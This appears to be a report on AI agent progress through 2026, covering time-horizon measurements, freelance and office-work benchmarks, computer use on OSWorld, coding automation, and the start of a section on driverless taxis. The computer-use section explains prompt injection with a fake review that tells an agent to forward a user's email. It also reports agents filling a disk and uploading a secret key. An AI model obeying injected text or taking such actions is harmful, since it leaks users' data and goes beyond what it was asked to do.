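Two statistical reviews from late 2026 support the trend more than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling rate changed by less than 10%, but that systematic errors in those times could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute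 and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length beyond thirty minutes. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### How quickly the horizon grew

The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and about every four and a half months during 2025 by Greenblatt's estimate. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who has since joined METR, made a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. Opus 4.6 was then released, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by March the forecast looked much too conservative, as Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The uncertainty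 range for the Opus 4.6 estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had so few tasks long enough to make the model fail.

Forecasts made by a panel that spring became outdated even sooner. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked for predictions of the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for AI experts, 3.5 for superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and 3 for the general public.

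On 8 May, while people were still submitting forecasts, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This beat the public's forecast for December and was about twenty minutes short of the experts'. It covered more than four-fifths of the rise that the experts expected over eight months. The timing was partly accidental, because METR can take weeks to test a model and publish the result, so a new figure may describe an ability that has existed for some time. Even so, a conclusion in April that agents had stalled at an hour and a half would have been wrong by the middle of May.

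The panel also forecast when a model would reach 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more. The experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028 and the public's 2037. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from Mythos Preview's horizon. Models would reach it in about October 2026 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in about February 2027 if it doubles every seven.

This milestone may well have arrived already. An indirect estimate for 1 September 2026, which converts a general index of AI test scores into METR's units, puts the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours. Even if that is three times too high, the milestone came about four years before the experts' date. Direct measurement had become difficult by then, and METR has warned since May that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving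 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's attempt to measure more capable models, with much longer tasks and some that no program can score.

### Real freelance projects

The clearest evidence that agents were late outside programming is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety built with the company Scale AI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects, most of them past work that the researchers bought from freelancers. The projects include architecture, animation, product design, music and data analysis. They had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours, and had cost a median of $200 and an average of $633.

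An agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Trained judges compare its work with what the professional delivered. The agent's work passes if it is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The judges agree more than 94% of the time.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects, or about six of the 240. This result is much stronger evidence about the "year of the agent" than an anecdote about a drop-down menu. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3%, and Claude Fable 5 15.8%, or about 38 projects.

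Better models explain only part of the increase. For the 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise their work. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had the same set-up apart from the spending limit, so the near doubling between them probably reflects a better model.

Acceptable results were also expensive. The spending limit for Fable 5 was $150 per project. If every project had reached that limit, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the average professional charged. The actual cost was lower because many projects ended under the limit, but it doesn't include paying a person to find the one acceptable result in six.

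AI systems can't yet take over that checking. The center built an automated judge and tuned it until it agreed with human judges about earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as people did, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's. To see that the bathroom picture was a fake, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at it from several sides, and [operating programs through the screen] is among the things agents do worst. The critic agent presumably misses some faults for the same reason.

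The agents' success rate stays flat or rises slightly as projects take humans longer, so METR's kind of curve doesn't fit. Agents finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe a piece of music or try out a fast video game, which a professional can do quickly. The pattern is uncertain because there were so few successes. Still, if the main problem were small errors adding up over many steps, the longest projects should have the worst results, so missing skills seem to be the bigger obstacle in this kind of work.

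A high score on the index wouldn't be conclusive either, because the researchers left out projects that involve talking to the client and projects whose success can be judged only after a wait. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores to rise along with AI's real usefulness, but argue that such well-defined, self-contained tasks can't show that AI could do a whole job.

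### What agents can and can't do by late 2026

OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company announced that it had met the goal on time. This was OpenAI's own assessment, and its definition of the intern includes no minimum success rate.

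The company's next figures, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), show how much that omission matters. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Agents that can sometimes do three days' work alone are useful, but because they fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, someone has to check everything they produce.

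In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used the same data to criticize forecasts based on METR's tests. Naam's comparison puts the 26.7-hour estimate at 133 times OpenAI's own 80% horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

The gap between tests and real work is surely large, but a factor of 133 probably exaggerates it. The 26.7-hour figure is converted from other tests, and real work includes tasks that no one could complete as written, which Naam also discusses. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Impossible tasks affect the 50% figures less. In the autumn, OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, while Opus 4.6 had reached a 50% success rate on METR's tasks of about 12 hours the previous winter.

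To test agents on office work, Epoch AI's staff gave six models 11 of their own regular tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models earned 65% of the available points on average. The share of work saved would be smaller than that, because someone still has to find what is wrong in each draft. A month later, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an employee.

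Agents do better in simulated workplaces. The ORGWorld benchmark tests them on nine-hour working days with changing duties and company rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). If each day were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week only about one week in six.

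Agents have improved least at the parts of long tasks that require judgment. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and called it a substantial step up on tasks whose results are easy to verify. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when METR had models design new tests of AI for its November report, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model on millions of programs because a computer can check each one, but only an experienced researcher can tell whether a proposed test is worth running, and may need months to find out.

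## Reliable use of ordinary programs and websites

Since 2022, companies have been promising AI that can run errands such as booking a hotel room. Booking a room takes a person about ten minutes, far less than the freelance projects that most agents failed to complete. AI passed the human baseline on the standard test of short computer tasks at the end of 2025, roughly when forecasters expected, but everyday use lagged. In late 2026, agents could complete most short errands, but they still failed often enough that a careful user would check the result.

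"Computer use" means operating software as a person does, by looking at the screen, moving a mouse and typing. Most automation relies instead on an API, a connection through which one program sends commands to another, and somebody has to build that connection for each program. An agent that can use the ordinary screen doesn't need an API (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*), so in principle it can work with any program or website.

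### One hotel booking, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a double room in Lyon for two nights at under €150 a night, with free cancellation. A control program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model. The model identifies what is on the screen and outputs an action, such as clicking a particular point or typing a line of text. The control program performs the action, waits a few seconds and takes the next screenshot. A short task takes about 30 of these rounds.

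An agent has to read the screen correctly. It may use a price that leaves out tax, or start reading results before a cancellation filter has loaded. Websites also change their layouts and block visitors that look like bots. XLANG Lab, the research group behind the best-known tests of computer use, and its collaborators ran their newest test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), on their own copies of 31 websites to avoid layout changes and bot blocking. The scores therefore leave out obstacles that real users meet.

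The agent then has to click in the right place. According to LLM Stats, the two main causes of failure in 2024 were misplaced clicks and not knowing how the software worked. Misplaced clicks are much rarer now. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding small controls in professional software, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an accuracy of 92.7% for the model of that name, released in September 2026, and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A miss often does little harm, because the agent can see from the next screenshot that nothing happened and try again.

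An AI agent can aim a click correctly and still miss if the target moves. In one of XLANG Lab's tasks, a promotional pop-up drifts across a travel site. A person can close it easily, but by the time the agent's click arrives, the close button has moved.

An agent booking a hotel room often needs the user's help to log in and pay. The site may require a password, a code from the user's phone or proof that the visitor is human. The agent can't undo the payment for a non-refundable room, so carefully designed products have the user confirm it first. These interruptions make the booking safer but reduce the time the agent saves the user.

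Finally, the agent should compare the confirmation page with the request. Agents often skip this check. In *OSWorld 2.0*, every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. Some also did damage. One agent filled the disk with audio files, and another uploaded a project containing a secret access key to a code-sharing site.

A web page can also contain instructions aimed at the agent. For example, a fake hotel review might include an instruction to forward the user's email to a stranger. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the model receives both the user's request and the page's text as input and has no certain way to tell which to obey. On a broader set of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports that the failure rate fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. However, an attacker can put the same text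 in front of thousands of agents and needs only a few to obey it.

### What companies and forecasters expected

Adept, a start-up founded in 2022, wanted to build a model that could use every program a person can. That September it showed a model that could search property listings and update sales records in a web browser. In January 2024 the company Rabbit announced a $199 pocket device that was supposed to operate apps for its owner, but at launch it worked with only a handful. In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use for Claude as an experimental feature and warned that it made mistakes. OpenAI followed with Operator in January 2025, ChatGPT agent in July and the Atlas browser in October.

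At the end of 2024 the investment firm Radical Ventures (2025) predicted that web agents would go mainstream in 2025 and become consumer AI's next "killer application". AI 2027, a scenario of AI progress published in April 2025, described agents that could order a burrito or add up a budget spreadsheet but would "struggle to get widespread usage".

The scenario's forecasts for test scores were bolder: 65% on the OSWorld benchmark by August 2025, 80% inside a leading lab by December, and 80% in a public model by April 2026. In the AI Digest survey, whose results Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for the same benchmark was 60% by the end of 2025. The best score at the time of the survey was 24.5%.

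### OSWorld and its scores

XLANG Lab released OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 computer tasks, in April 2024. The tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document or duplicating slides, take a person about two minutes each. Each task starts on a prepared virtual computer, and a script checks the computer's final state, regardless of the steps the agent took. According to Steel.dev, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best early model completed 12.24%. The people were computer science students who hadn't seen the tasks before, so someone who knew the software could do much better.

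XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (July 2025) presented a revised version of the OSWorld benchmark. The revision repaired faulty tasks and let the lab rerun some systems under standard conditions.

| Date | Leading score | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 12.2% | |
| Start of 2025 | 24.5% | |
| 3 October 2025 | 69.9% | 65% by August 2025 (AI 2027) |
| End of 2025 | 72.6% | 60% (survey median); 80% inside a lab (AI 2027) |
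| June 2026 | 85.0% in a public model | 80% in a public model by April 2026 (AI 2027) |
| August 2026 | 90.2% | |

Scores beat the survey's median by more than 12 points and ran at most about two months behind AI 2027's forecasts for public systems. Nobody outside the labs can easily check the forecast for a private model. The June figure is for Claude Fable 5 (R&D World, 2026), and the August figure is for a system built specifically for computer use (Yutori, *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, 2026).

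AI systems passed the human baseline on OSWorld between October 2025 and the spring of 2026, depending on which results count. A start-up announced a score above the baseline on 21 October 2025, but some readers suspected that its system had been trained on the test. Epoch AI first put the best score of the year at 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which beats the baseline by less than one task. By May 2026, Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* listed three general-purpose models above the baseline: Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.5%, Kimi K2.6 at 73.1% and GPT-5.4 at 75%.

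The scores aren't strictly comparable because the test kept changing. The July 2025 update altered most of the tasks, XLANG Lab later rewrote a tenth of the instructions, and another tenth of the tasks depend on live web data. Epoch AI notes that an agent can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface, for example by writing a short program that edits the file directly. This matters less for the newest results, since Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August using only the screen, mouse and keyboard. More importantly, OSWorld consists of two-minute tasks in one or two programs, which are a small part of what people do on computers.

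### Harder tests

XLANG Lab itself responded in June 2026 with OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. One task is to claim travel expenses. The agent has to follow a guide, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges, react to a message that arrives halfway through and ask the user about an inconsistency.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks, although it scored over 83% on the older test. It earned 54.8% in partial credit, which counts how many of a task's roughly 27 checkpoints the agent met. Partial credit can overstate how useful the work is, since an expense claim with a quarter of its fields wrong would still be rejected. Much of the later progress looks better in partial credit than in completed tasks. In September, Steel.dev listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% partial credit and 41.7% of tasks completed,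 on a version with modified tasks and grading. It listed the specialised agent Simular Sai at 73.0% partial credit and 28.25% completed. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a partial credit score of 72.6% on a subset that works offline.

Task length explains only part of the difficulty. Of the tasks that people could finish in under half an hour, 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard, though there were few such tasks and the averages include some weaker models. The hard ones required agents to react quickly, for example to close a drifting pop-up, or to inspect a picture or video.

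*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports more favorable results for agents. Its tasks average 9.2 interdependent subgoals and involve about 3.5 programs, but Claude Opus 5 still scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld. It sometimes took more than 50 further actions after completing a task, and on a real computer any of those could spoil the finished work.

### Doing the same task twice

A benchmark score is an average over tasks, but a user cares whether the agent that booked last month's room will book this month's. Researchers measure this with a score called pass^k, the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

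C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts has a success rate of 80%, but its pass^3 is 56/120, or only 47%.

For *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld tasks. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. On the other 42% or so, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, had an average success rate of 70.2% and solved 61.2% of tasks in all three attempts. That second figure would have been about 35% if every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, so its failures were concentrated on particular tasks, as in METR's tests.

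The researchers then changed the screen's appearance in ways unrelated to the task. The share of tasks that Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three attempts fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. Removing the randomness from the models' outputs made two small models more consistent and a third less consistent.

Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers spelled out what counted as success, the share of tasks the GPT-5 agent completed in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Some of the apparent unreliability therefore comes from vague test instructions. But people give vague instructions too, and an agent that interprets them differently each time will seem unreliable. Letting a simulated user explain what had gone wrong, with up to five retries, raised the share to 63.2%.

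A model's average score can stay the same even when many of its results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how well models use individual parts of web pages such as menus and date pickers, the small model GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in each of two successive runs, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different result the second time. None of these repeated trials covers the strongest models of late 2026, which are probably more consistent.

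### Few people used the products

At the end of 2025, Radical Ventures marked as wrong its own prediction that web agents would reach the mainstream. None had, mainly because they worked well in demonstrations but weren't reliable enough for everyday use. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) marked the project's own forecast of weak usage correct.

Usage figures are scarce. The technology news site The Information reported that ChatGPT agent had about four million weekly users soon after its launch and fewer than a million some months later. OpenAI had many potential users for the agent, since ChatGPT as a whole reached 1.2 billion active users in 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

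OpenAI closed Atlas in August 2026, less than ten months after its launch, although Altman had called it a once-in-a-decade opportunity. Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026) reports that Atlas never found its audience and that Comet, Perplexity's rival browser, was also losing momentum. The closure is weaker evidence about reliability than it looks, because OpenAI moved the same functions into another app that doesn't require people to change browsers. Wallstreetcn's *297天后回收Atlas，OpenAI产品战略之变* also links the closure to a wider retreat in which OpenAI dropped its video app Sora. One student told Wallstreetcn that Atlas had kept improving over more than 280 days of use.

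Even a fairly reliable agent may not be worth using for errands. Suppose an agent makes nonrefundable €300 bookings and gets the dates wrong on one in 50. The user then loses an average of €6 per booking to save about ten minutes. Checking every booking would avoid the loss but save less time. Bad code is easier to catch and discard, which may be why coding agents spread much faster than agents for errands.

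### Has the milestone arrived?

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters that the model could fill out forms and navigate web pages "often at superhuman speed", and research executive Mia Glaese said computer use was now bringing people real value every day. Fortune (2026) noted that the demonstration video was staged. OpenAI also showed the model booking an appointment at a vehicle licensing office and searching for an apartment, the sort of errands companies had been promising.

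There is a good argument that agents can already use ordinary programs and websites reliably. OSWorld 2.0 tests professional work that takes an hour or more, and an agent that fails to file an expense claim may still be able to book a room. On two-minute tasks, the best systems score far above the human baseline. They also click accurately and misbehave much less than they did in the summer. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the November model also beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional workflows, at less than a third of the cost.

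But early users of that model complained of unproductive loops and tasks that ended too soon, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (2026). OpenAI believes some of these users missed last-minute improvements. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad*, published in October 2026, still listed multi-step workflows and checking finished work among the company's research goals. GPT-6.2 Astra has the top score on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at 47.5%, according to Snorkel AI.

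AI systems reached the test-score milestone about on time. Reliable use is better graded as partly met, because a 90% score means one failure in ten even on clean, prepared computers, without logins, bot checks or hostile pages. Mainstream use, which Radical Ventures expected in 2025, is overdue. The reliability grade could change quickly if someone ran the late-2026 models ten times each on ordinary errands on live websites and they succeeded nearly every time.

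## Automated software development

Programmers adopted AI agents much faster than people booking hotels did, and some of the boldest forecasts of 2025 were about code. AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, though this happened later than the company's CEO had forecast. The time it saves programmers is smaller than its share of the code suggests, and the size of the saving is disputed. The amount of software that reaches users has also grown much less than the amount of code.

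### Who writes the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, which means by September. He added that in twelve months it "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". He expected programmers to keep specifying what the software should do and making the main design decisions. People who repeat the forecast often omit the "may" and the continuing role for programmers, though both are in the transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

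He didn't say whose code he meant or which code counted. In October 2025 he called the forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when asked whether that meant all of the company's code, he said it held on many teams, "not uniformly". Greenblatt checked the claim that month in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, partly by talking to Anthropic staff. He estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, and about 90% on only a minority of teams. Counting single-use scripts would bring the company's share closer to 90%.

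Outside the labs, the forecast was far too high. The Information asked Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI wrote about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's estimate from surveys is weak evidence, but it would have to be very inaccurate for the true figure to be 90%.

Some individual programmers reached 100% within months. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he hadn't written any code himself for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). Across the company, Claude wrote more than 80% of merged lines in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. This is probably an undercount, because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote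 and the total includes files that ordinary programs generate automatically. If Claude wrote 82% of the lines and such programs generated 9%, for example, Claude wrote 82/91, or 90%, of the lines that weren't generated automatically. So Anthropic probably reached Amodei's figure in the first half of 2026, four to nine months late.

The share of code written by AI also rose quickly at some ordinary companies. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a mid-sized business software company where about 90% of proposed code changes carried an "AI-created" label by April 2026, though they don't know how staff applied the label. Nobody has a good figure for the worldwide share. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that just over 5% of public commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub carried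 Claude Code's signature by early 2026, but many developers save an AI's work under their own names. By mid-2026 GitHub was receiving 275 million commits a week, compared with about a billion in all of 2025. People can't have typed most of that increase, so the worldwide share may have become very high, but this is a guess.

### AI 2027 and its grades

In the AI 2027 scenario, whose forecasts for computer use were fairly accurate, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI that is especially good at AI research. The company first automates its coding, then goes from there to superintelligence during 2027.

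In February 2026 AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario, estimated how fast events had moved compared with it, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. Averaging over categories of predictions gave about 65%, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%. The group preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

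One of the clearest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives a model real bug reports from open-source projects and checks whether its fixes pass the projects' own tests. The scenario forecast that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score had risen to 74.5% by then, less than a fifth of the forecast increase, and reached 81% by the end of the year. By mid-2026 Anthropic considered the benchmark saturated, meaning that models had little left to gain on it, so this milestone was met late. OpenAI's annualised revenue, by contrast, exceeded the forecast, reaching about $20 billion in 2025 rather than the expected $18 billion.

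Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, was behind schedule. In the scenario, it refers to the speed-up of a leading company's research on AI software, which was forecast to reach 1.9x by the end of 2026. At the end of 2025, the authors put uplift at roughly the level they had originally assumed for the start of the story. However, they had also lowered their estimate of the starting level. Much of the gap therefore existed when they published the scenario, so it is weak evidence of how fast uplift grew afterwards.

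In August 2026 the authors raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may reflect real acceleration, but they had removed older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the new estimate isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one. Uplift still lagged well behind most of the other measures.

### How much time AI saves

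The best evidence that AI did little to speed up developers in early 2025 is a randomised trial by METR. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists and machine-learning researchers expected nearly 40%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, as METR (2026) restates in its report on a later trial. After the trial, the developers still thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

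The trial was small, and its participants needed little help because they already knew the code. The tools also improved quickly. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that a slowdown caused by AI was believable in February 2025 but much harder to believe a few months later.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. The intervals run from 38% less to 9% more for the original group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one, so both include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did held back tasks they didn't want to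 risk having to do without it. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take a day by hand, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 70% on the other four. AI would save 31% of the time overall, but the trial would measure only 5% if the developer submitted just the first six.

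METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. The second trial is therefore decent evidence that the slowdown had ended for most developers, but very weak evidence about the size of any speed-up. Surveys don't establish its size either. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR's first trial is a good reason to agree.

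### Amdahl's law

Even a very large speed-up in writing code may only slightly shorten a software project, because the rest of the work still takes as long as before. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with several processors, and it applies equally to work done by people.

Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and AI speeds up a share *s* of it by a factor *k*. The rest of the job still takes 1 − *s*, and the faster part now takes *s*/*k*. The total speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

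1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

As *k* grows, *s*/*k* shrinks towards zero, so the total can never exceed 1/(1 − *s*).

A programmer might spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the other 20 on design, meetings, testing and review. If AI made the coding eight times as fast, it would take 2.5 hours and the whole week's work would take 22.5, an overall speed-up of 1.78x. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the overall speed-up would be only 2x, because the other 20 hours of work would remain.

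The 90% in Amodei's forecast is a share of code, while the *s* in Amdahl's law is a share of working time, so the forecast does not imply that programmers should be up to ten times as fast. AI can also raise its share of the code by writing things nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each line still needed as much other work as before, the amount of code could at most double. The eightfold increase therefore suggests that the mix of work has changed.

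Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what the eightfold increase in code implies for researchers' output. Not all of Kwa's colleagues agree with the analysis. In the simplest version, Kwa assumes that extra code is useful even without a matching increase in other work, but that each addition is worth less than the last. A researcher's output then grows by a factor of *M*^β, where *M* is the growth in code and β is the share of time the researcher used to spend coding. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, output grows 2.83x. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x, after allowing for AI helping less with high-stakes code.

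The weakest assumption in this estimate is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same extent, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the uplift is around 2x. Kwa also gives examples of barely useful code written at METR, such as a tool that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out any help AI gives with work other than code, which is surely too pessimistic.

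Research also needs computing power, which faster programmers don't provide. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Greenblatt, in which the overall research speedup equals the researchers' uplift raised to the power of 0.55. A 2.5x uplift for researchers would then speed up research by about 1.7x, not far from the 1.9x that AI 2027 forecast for the end of 2026. If Kwa is roughly right, the scenario's uplift forecast may prove much more accurate than its early grades suggested.

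### From code to released software

Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the extra code turns into finished software. They compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who started using AI tools with similar developers who had been active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted autocomplete, which suggests code as they type, or agents, which edit code while they supervise.

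| What the developer produced | Increase with autocomplete | Further increase with supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 10% | 20% |

Excluding agents that run unsupervised, commits rose by about 140% with AI, far more than the 30% rise in releases. The usual summary compares that 30% with a 180% rise in coding activity, which is less fair because the 180% counts commits by those agents.

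If coding became 2.4 times as fast and releases came 1.3 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that coding made up roughly 40% of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 65%, unless AI also sped up the other work, as it has begun to do. Demirer and colleagues fitted a model to the autocomplete results and found that supervised agents raised commits and pull requests by much more than the model predicts from the extra lines alone, probably because agents also help to assemble and document changes.

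More releases haven't yet led to more use. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Either many of the new apps are poor or people have no attention to spare for them, and the data don't show which. The study also excludes software that companies write for themselves or for other businesses. The developers it covers adopted their tools by December 2025, so it mostly predates the much stronger agents of 2026.

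He and colleagues found a larger effect in that kind of business software. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The 802 developers reached it in the tenth month. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the pull requests got bigger, so developers weren't simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Comparing developers with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months gives a more cautious estimate of 1.5x. Conditions at the company were unusually favourable, with no limits on AI spending, and its older code showed almost no gain.

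The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because a pull request comes well before a release. The GitHub developers who adopted Claude Code increased their pull requests by 146% but their releases by only 29%. He and colleagues didn't measure how much more software customers received, and that increase may also have been much smaller than the doubling in pull requests.

The studies differ on why the gains grow over time. In the GitHub data, the effect of Claude Code rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, and Demirer and colleagues think better models matter more than practice. At the software company, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, with no clear jump after any of three major model releases. If practice matters most, companies that started using AI late in 2026 can expect to wait most of a year for a doubling, however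 good the models are.

Code review has kept pace worst of any part of the job. Each reviewer at the software company handled about twice as many pull requests, automated reviewers soon covered more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, but some kinds of damage take longer than a few months to appear. Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck. When it ran an automated reviewer over its past changes, the tool caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed all the bugs behind these incidents, so the tool clearly helps, but about two-thirds would have got past both the engineers and the tool.

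## Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis need a far lower error rate than coding agents because their mistakes can kill people, while a programmer can usually undo a coding agent's mistakes. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, removed the driver for paying passengers in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, slightly before the 2021 date that several rivals had set. But the industry was badly wrong in forecasting huge numbers of driverless taxis. Six years later, Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles, under a third of the number of yellow cabs that New York City licenses.

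### What the companies forecast

Most of these forecasts come from press releases and company presentations, and none includes a probability. "Level 4" means a car drives itself in a set area and under set conditions, with nobody ready to take over.

| Who and when | Wording | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
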